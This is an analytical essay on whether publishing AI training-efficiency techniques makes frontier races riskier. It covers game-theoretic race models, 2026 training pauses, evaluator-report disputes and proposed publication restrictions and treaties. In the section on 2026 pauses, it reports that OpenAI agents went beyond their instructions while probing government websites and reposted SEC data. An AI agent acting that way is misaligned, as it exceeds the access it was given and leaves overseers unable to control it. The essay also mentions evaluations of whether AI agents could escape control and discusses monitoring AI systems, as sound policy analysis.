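"Information" in this model means knowing how capable one's rivals are, which a developer might learn from test scores or spies. It doesn't mean sharing methods. A company could know a rival's scores without knowing how to reproduce them, and companies using the same published methods might not know who had more chips. The finding that information can increase risk is therefore about disclosing capability, and quoting it as evidence against publishing techniques is a mistake. However, a paper that describes a technique can also reveal capability, because rivals who read that a company has doubled its training efficiency learn something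 about how strong the company is.

### Adding a published technique

Armstrong and colleagues don't model publication, but it is easy to add to their model. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and the follower's is 1.0, both teams know this, and e = 1. The lead is then 0.6 and the risk is 40%.

If a technique is new to both developers and adds 0.3 to each, the lead and the risk stay the same. A scale-invariant technique would have this effect if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. But if the leader already had the technique, only the follower gains from publication, so the lead falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

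The effect of publishing also depends on who invented the technique. If the follower discovers it and keeps it secret, the lead again falls to 0.3. If the follower publishes it and the leader adopts it, the lead returns to 0.6 and the risk returns to 40%. Companies behind the frontier now publish many of the best-known techniques, so in this model some of their papers would leave the leaders more time for safety than secrecy would.

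Publication might also bring in a new developer. In the model, only the gap between the top two developers affects the outcome, so a newcomer with a capability of 0.9 changes nothing. A newcomer with a capability of 1.4 takes second place, cuts the lead to 0.2 and raises the risk to 80%. The weaker newcomer is harmless only because the model leaves out what losers do. For the same reason, the model can't represent Bostrom's worry about a larger pool of developers who could each cause a disaster.

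Even an equal gain for everyone may reduce care, because the leader gives up more capability during a safety test of fixed length when AI is improving faster. Suppose faster progress raises the capability a leader must give up for complete safety from 1 unit to 1.5. A lead of 0.6 then allows a safety level of only 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the risk rises from 40% to 60% although the lead hasn't changed.

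### How decisive a small lead is

In the model so far, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

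exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A lead of 0.3 in the score gives a 57% chance when m is 1, 86% when m is 6, and 99.8% when m is 20.

If the race's decisiveness, m, is low enough, both sides choose complete safety because cutting corners hardly improves their chances of winning. Risk generally rises with decisiveness. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, which in the paper's main example are those with m above 6.

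Learning a rival's position can make a state more or less careful. A state that finds it is far behind has little to gain by taking risks. Two states that find they are level may both cut safety to get slightly ahead, but only if a small lead matters a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, close rivals quickly become safer as decisiveness (the advantage a small lead gives) falls. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak competitors taking chances, and it declines more slowly as decisiveness falls.

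A few months' lead in today's AI market may not matter much, because customers can switch to a better model. It could matter far more if AI systems began to speed up their own development. If so, publishing a technique would have little effect on how careful the leaders are now but a much larger effect later, which fits Bostrom's and Sutskever's idea of starting open and closing later.

Publication could also make a race more decisive, so that the winner depends less on luck and more on who spends most and moves fastest. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when developers must search through many uncertain ideas, and high when they know how effort translates into success. A detailed recipe for training a model reduces that uncertainty.

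Their historical examples fit this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what the project required. The United States spent heavily and later went ahead with its first test, although some scientists still feared it might ignite the atmosphere.

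The missile race of the 1950s shows what can happen when a country wrongly thinks it is behind. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States responded by building quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

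Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also consider what happens if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Weaker competitors then have more reason to be careful, because they could cause a disaster even if they lost. But each side also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it has more reason to neglect them. The second effect is larger, so total risk rises. In their summary of the work, they warn readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including theirs.

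### More firms and more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives earlier and is more dangerous.

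Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI, and extra resources make it safer. Above that number, extra resources make it more dangerous, and firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so while others are racing it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

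An efficiency technique that everyone adopts is a little like extra resources, since each firm can do more with the same chips. If so, publishing it could make a race between two or three firms safer by letting them put more into both speed and safety. But publication might also let more firms enter, which would tend to make the race less safe. The comparison with extra resources isn't exact, because a technique that makes training cheaper may not help with testing or security.

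### When everyone publishes everything

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a very different conclusion about openness. He calculates that if all developers published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together.

His model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if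 it finishes earlier.

Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone and maximises their total payoff. These are his results for three developers:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but with a head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
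| Separate research, with no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Immediate publication of all findings | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, which is the loss from getting the rewards a month later. The racing developer's threshold also includes 0.075 for the prize and 0.005 because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own research creates.

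Immediate publication removes both of these extra reasons to hurry. Every discovery reaches the rivals at once, so nobody can get ahead, and speed no longer helps a developer win the prize. Publication also changes the trade-off between time and danger. When the three developers work separately, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier finish but counts only a third of the added danger. When they share everything, one developer's extra research brings the common finishing date forward by a third as much as if all three had done the same, and it adds a third as much danger. Each developer therefore faces the same trade-off as the group.

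Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this:

- A delay before publication gives the publishing developer a head start. By his figures, each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so three months would improve them by about 25%.
- Developers may keep some of their research private, and then they have a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

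There are other reasons for caution. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also adjusted the value of a head start so that racing developers would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. If he starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%, but there is much less to gain. A research share of 0.06% would mean stopping nearly all capability work, which is hard to imagine from companies that need better models to attract customers. The calculation leaves out revenue during the takeoff.

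The model also gives every developer the same compute. In reality, a company with more chips could train a better AI system from the same published methods, which fits the view that computing power decides who leads. Complete openness might then shift the race from finding better methods to buying more chips. The model also keeps the number of developers fixed when they publish, although cheaper training could allow others to join. In most of Gan's calculations, more developers mean more danger, with the risk rising from 53% with two developers to 81% with four or five.

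So the result is a good argument for complete, reciprocal openness under the right conditions, much like the argument for Plan A. It doesn't apply to one company that publishes an optimiser and keeps its other discoveries secret, because rivals can still win the prize by moving faster, and the optimiser helps them do that.

### Pausing to let a rival catch up

The models described so far have developers make one choice and stick to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time, anywhere from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company's capability stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment, and the risk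 grows or stays the same as capability rises further above it.

A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Whether the companies race depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both possible.
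- Above (1 − g)α, companies can restrain themselves, and racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a quarter of full speed, they rise to 0.75 and 1.5, so racing remains attractive at higher levels of danger. An efficiency technique that speeds up capability research more than safety research would probably raise the boundaries too.

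When the companies restrain themselves, the leader may pause until the follower catches up, after which both advance together no faster than safety knowledge does. Here the leader's care narrows the lead, whereas Armstrong and colleagues expect a narrower lead to make the leader less careful. Fudenberg and Koh add that the follower has a reason to hurry, because the leader would be less willing to wait if the follower fell further behind. A published technique that helped the follower catch up could therefore make a joint slowdown easier to reach, provided both companies expected one.

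That expectation can change what the leader does. In one example, the leader has a small lead, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the boundaries are again 0.5 and 1. If the leader expects the follower to slow down after catching up, it will wait. If it expects the follower to go on racing, waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so it races, even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

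Secrecy about capability makes restraint harder. Suppose rivals see a company's progress only when it releases a model, six months after building it, and safety advances half as fast as development at full speed. A company that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before anyone notices. When the danger is in the middle range, restraint may last only if the delay before rivals notice is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten it by tracking companies' internal progress.

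### Why the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion from Gan about developers that are exactly level. In the public version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, level developers take no precautions if there is any enmity between them, and disaster is certain. In Gan's model, developers that share everything are also level, but the risk is 6%. The results differ because developers in the first model can still get ahead by giving up safety, whereas in Gan's model rivals immediately gain whatever a developer discovers, so no one can get ahead.

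This suggests that partial publication could be worse for safety than either complete secrecy or complete openness. Publishing some techniques can bring rivals close together while each still has private methods, chips or shortcuts that could win the race. None of these papers calculates the effects of a gradual move from secrecy to openness, so it is hard to say how much openness would be enough.

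The models also represent safety differently. Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let developers trade safety for speed directly. Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety research, and Fudenberg and Koh fix how fast safety knowledge grows. In these last two models, being careful means going more slowly. Gan's result is about the pace of research, so it doesn't cover skipping tests before a release. A company that could gain customers by skipping them would still be tempted to, even if all research findings were shared.

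He checks what happens if every developer has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The risk in a race falls from 75% to 54%, but the developers also raise their capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, which cancels some of the benefit. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4%.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits but did not agree to limit how fast they would work. He concludes that the accord could reduce risk by improving safety work but wouldn't slow the race.

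The value of disclosing capability depends on whether developers can respond to what they learn. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their safety level once, so learning that the race is close can only change that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can slow down when they see a rival do so and speed up if the rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for companies that release new AI models every few months and follow one another closely. Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumption might better fit the last few weeks before a decisive breakthrough, when developers would have little time to respond.

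### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had rivals close behind when it paused training of its latest models, a decision the Associated Press reported on 26 September 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described several incidents in which the company's agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

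Condon counted the September pause as the company's second in three months. The first, in July, followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

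On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, without an incident to prompt it, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

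These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that close rivals keep a developer from pausing. But both pauses were short compared with the leads Amodei describes. Anthropic's six-week delay was about half of a three-month lead, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. A leader that follows the formula of Armstrong and colleagues also gives up some of its lead for safety, but only as much as it can without letting a rival win. The pauses therefore don't show that either company would have accepted a six-month delay with a rival two months behind.

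The delays may also have set OpenAI and Anthropic back less than they seem to have. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold, and Anthropic's delay didn't affect the models it was already selling. Moving more than 100 specialists to safety work could turn out to be a larger sacrifice for Anthropic than the delay.

The companies may have slowed down for other reasons. OpenAI had just suffered embarrassing failures, and lawmakers were pressing the whole industry to be more careful. A company may also lose more from another public accident than from a short delay. The models mostly leave out such losses, which could make a company careful even if it had no lead.

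Gan's calculations suggest that one company's restraint helps only modestly. If one of his three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if all three followed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to UChicago News, they found that if one firm can convincingly commit to safer development, its rivals should slow down too.

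A company will struggle to make that commitment convincing when outsiders can't see its training runs. President Trump also said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the companies had no reason to expect a government limit on everyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) early that month that the companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. If an outside evaluator confirmed that a pause was real, rivals could respond to it with more confidence, and the company could still keep its efficiency techniques secret.

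## How publication is restricted now and what has been proposed

Developers mostly decide for themselves which efficiency techniques to publish, and the leading companies publish few. Some people want governments to make that decision instead. Their proposals range from checking papers before publication to an international ban on the research itself.

### What companies publish now

In 2023 OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its models, starting with GPT-4, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has commercial reasons for secrecy.

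Several open-weight companies, including DeepSeek, still publish their methods in detail, though others, such as Z.ai, have sometimes said little. These companies have not generally cut back on publishing, but none is obliged to continue.

### The dispute over evaluators' reports

Companies' efforts to protect their methods also affect what outside evaluators can tell the public. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

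The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

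Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. The company keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic said it couldn't make everything public, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

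Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers which important kinds of evidence were missing, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't easily judge whether METR chose the right one.

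Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to subject matter, since a study of how a company speeds up its research is more likely to reveal an efficiency technique than the earlier report, which was about whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control.

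Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts fits either a commercial motive or the safety argument for withholding techniques. Either way, withholding them from competitors also denies the public evidence about risk.

### Delaying publication voluntarily

The mildest proposal is for developers to delay publishing their most powerful techniques or to publish only those that seem harmless. Each developer would decide for itself, and nobody outside would check its decisions.

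In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on voluntary guidelines for research that combines DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that scientists may agree to restrictions when they aren't sure they can contain a new danger.

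The AI company Conjecture published an "infohazard policy" in 2022, with several levels of secrecy for information that might be dangerous. Kembery uses it as a case study and suggests what such policies might cover, including powerful ways to prune a model (remove parameters it doesn't need) and efficient ways to spread the work across many computers.

A company would have to judge these techniques before anyone knew what they would lead to. Its staff might disagree about the danger, and researchers who want recognition would have a personal reason to favour publication. Kembery thinks these problems make it more important to agree on rules in advance. He also rejects the objection that everyone has a right to share in scientific progress, saying it would be absurd to take this literally because companies already patent discoveries and require staff to sign confidentiality agreements.

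Voluntary delay restricts only the developers who choose it, and they are likely to be the more careful ones. Careless companies can keep publishing, as can careful ones that disagree about the danger. Delay is most useful when nobody else is close to finding the technique.

Even if all the leading companies kept their methods secret, they might not gain much time. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that other groups would then be limited to what they could learn from the open-source community, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

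Withholding techniques could do little harm to safety research if developers shared them privately with researchers they trusted. But that would leave out people the developers didn't know or didn't want to help, and each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

### Reviewing papers before publication

A government could instead require researchers to submit their work before publishing it. In Scher's version, organisations and researchers doing high-risk work would send their results to an official authority, which could use automated classifiers to check them quickly. They might also have to register their research plans in advance. Registration would help prevent people from doing forbidden research by accident and make it harder for those who did it anyway to plead ignorance. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review some research plans in America, but it is hard to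 predict what research will lead to.

If the law restricted only publication, a company could still use its own unpublished techniques to train better models. This would suit someone who wanted careful companies to keep their lead, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the leading companies too.

The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private researcher discovered it, unless the authorities decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

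Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant not to disclose or even use an invention that could affect national security. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography over the decades, according to Scher and colleagues. The Act would be a poor way to control efficiency techniques, because AI researchers can post their work online without applying for a patent.

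An American review would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already publish few of their training methods. It would also apply to American universities and independent researchers, but not to DeepSeek or Moonshot, so Chinese companies could keep publishing techniques for everyone to use. Unless China adopted similar rules, the review might restrict a lot of academic work without doing much to stop techniques from spreading.

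Some of that academic work would be safety research. A slow review would delay it, and a refusal to allow publication could deprive safety researchers of a useful tool. Many computer scientists also develop their code in public, which Scher says would have to change in high-risk fields. An authority could show withheld papers to approved safety researchers, but someone would have to decide who qualified.

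### Secrecy and the First Amendment

An American company may keep its own methods secret, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the government's power to stop people from publishing theirs. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a law classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

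Most efficiency techniques would probably fail this test. A paper about a better optimiser does no immediate harm, because someone must first use the technique to train a model, and that model must then do something dangerous. The government would have a better case against a technique that let people train a model with a known weapon-making ability on ordinary computers. Mark and Scher think the outcome may depend on whether a court accepts that misaligned AI poses a threat of the required kind.

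Earlier disputes about encryption suggest how courts might treat AI algorithms. In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence for encryption software, including Daniel Bernstein's program Snuffle. Bernstein argued that the rules stopped him from teaching his algorithm or discussing it at conferences, and the courts sided with him. The appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read and discuss, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open nationally. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also treated source code as protected speech, but held that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

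Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms but not model weights, since people don't exchange ideas by reading billions of parameters. If they are right, the government could block the release of a dangerous model more easily than the publication of a paper explaining how to train one cheaply. They think courts may give commercial research less protection than academic research.

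The nuclear precedent is also legally uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether information can be "born secret". Few courts have considered the question since, partly because a trial could force the government to reveal the secrets it wanted to protect.

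Congress would also have to pass a new law to give officials this power, and Mark and Scher warn that government rule-making may be too slow for AI. They support classifying dangerous research, so their doubts about its legality are more persuasive than an opponent's would be.

### A treaty against more efficient training

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would restrict the research as well as its publication. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt until AI could advance safely, which might take decades. Countries could go on using existing models but would limit the training of new ones:

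| Training compute | Rule for new training | Past example at this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Experiments for the original transformer paper (4 × 10¹⁹) |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* (2.3 × 10²²) |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴) |

Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

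Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3), a run of 10²² FLOP could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a small team could then do without permission what the treaty is meant to ban. A major discovery could shorten that time. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

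Article VIII of the treaty restricts research that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop superintelligence, or make general-purpose AI much more capable. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into ways of training a model across many small, scattered groups of chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Plan A, by contrast, would make nearly all frontier research public.

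A technical body with a representative from each member country would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Its decisions would matter a lot because the draft is vague about whether it restricts ordinary efficiency techniques. Muon, for example, roughly halves the compute needed for training, which may not count as a dramatic reduction. But according to the commentary on Article VIII, the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI training more efficient, which would include Muon.

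Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on chips would not be enough without limits on research. They suggest governments could start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

The treaty would apply to both careful and careless developers, so it would slow careless developers without helping careful ones stay ahead. The United States would also give up its present lead. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they don't think any developer is on course to make superintelligence safe.

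Many small safety experiments could continue without approval. Researchers repeating *Alignment Pretraining* would need permission for each model, and inspectors would check that they used only approved training methods. Nobody could train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP to see whether a new kind of misbehaviour appeared at that scale. In return, safety researchers would have much longer to work before anyone built a more dangerous system.

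The treaty would also give governments new powers to inspect computers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. They argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people could control superintelligence. They suggest oversight by several countries and narrowly defined powers as safeguards.

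### Checking for forbidden research

Under the treaty, countries would check one another's compliance rather than rely on trust alone. Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research or make it less likely. Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher considers a group of eight H100s effectively undetectable, since he knows of no method that could reliably find all such groups. Eight H100s were enough for half of the techniques Barnett traced.

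But small experiments are a poor guide to what works at a larger scale, so a secret team would need more chips to find out which ideas were worth using. Inspectors would be more likely to notice a larger project.

Inspectors could also examine the code for every large training run on monitored chips and reject any run that used a new method. Someone might invent a better optimiser in a hidden laboratory but be unable to use it on a large model. This check would work less well against techniques for training capable models on a few chips, because people using them wouldn't need a monitored data centre.

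People may be easier to monitor than small experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The treaty would allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The nuclear industry provides precedents. Full-time government inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an international centre founded in 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

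Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also thinks criminalising the research would deter most people. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10% of its previous level, though he admits this is speculative.

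If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a 90% cut in effort would stretch the 4.2 years in the earlier calculation to 42. The delay might be shorter, because researchers could drop less useful work and keep pursuing the most promising ideas.

AI systems that can do research themselves would make checking harder. Today a secret project needs human experts, any of whom might report it. Once AI can do most of the work, the project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model. But according to Scher, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

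Scher also warns that governments could use some of these methods to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents, and he is unsure how well countries could verify a ban. He co-wrote the treaty and the studies of verification and American law, so independent researchers still need to test his conclusions.

### When a country stays out

A halt by one country might not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt in other countries, developers there might catch up within a couple of years.

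Members of the treaty would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside it. They could also impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project themselves. To encourage countries to join, the treaty would let members buy chips and use them under supervision.

Chip controls would still be useful if a technique leaked, because a country without enough chips couldn't use it on a large scale, whereas a secrecy law would offer no protection after a leak. But chip controls would fail if someone found a way to build dangerous AI with very little compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and argue that governments should act before anyone makes such a discovery.
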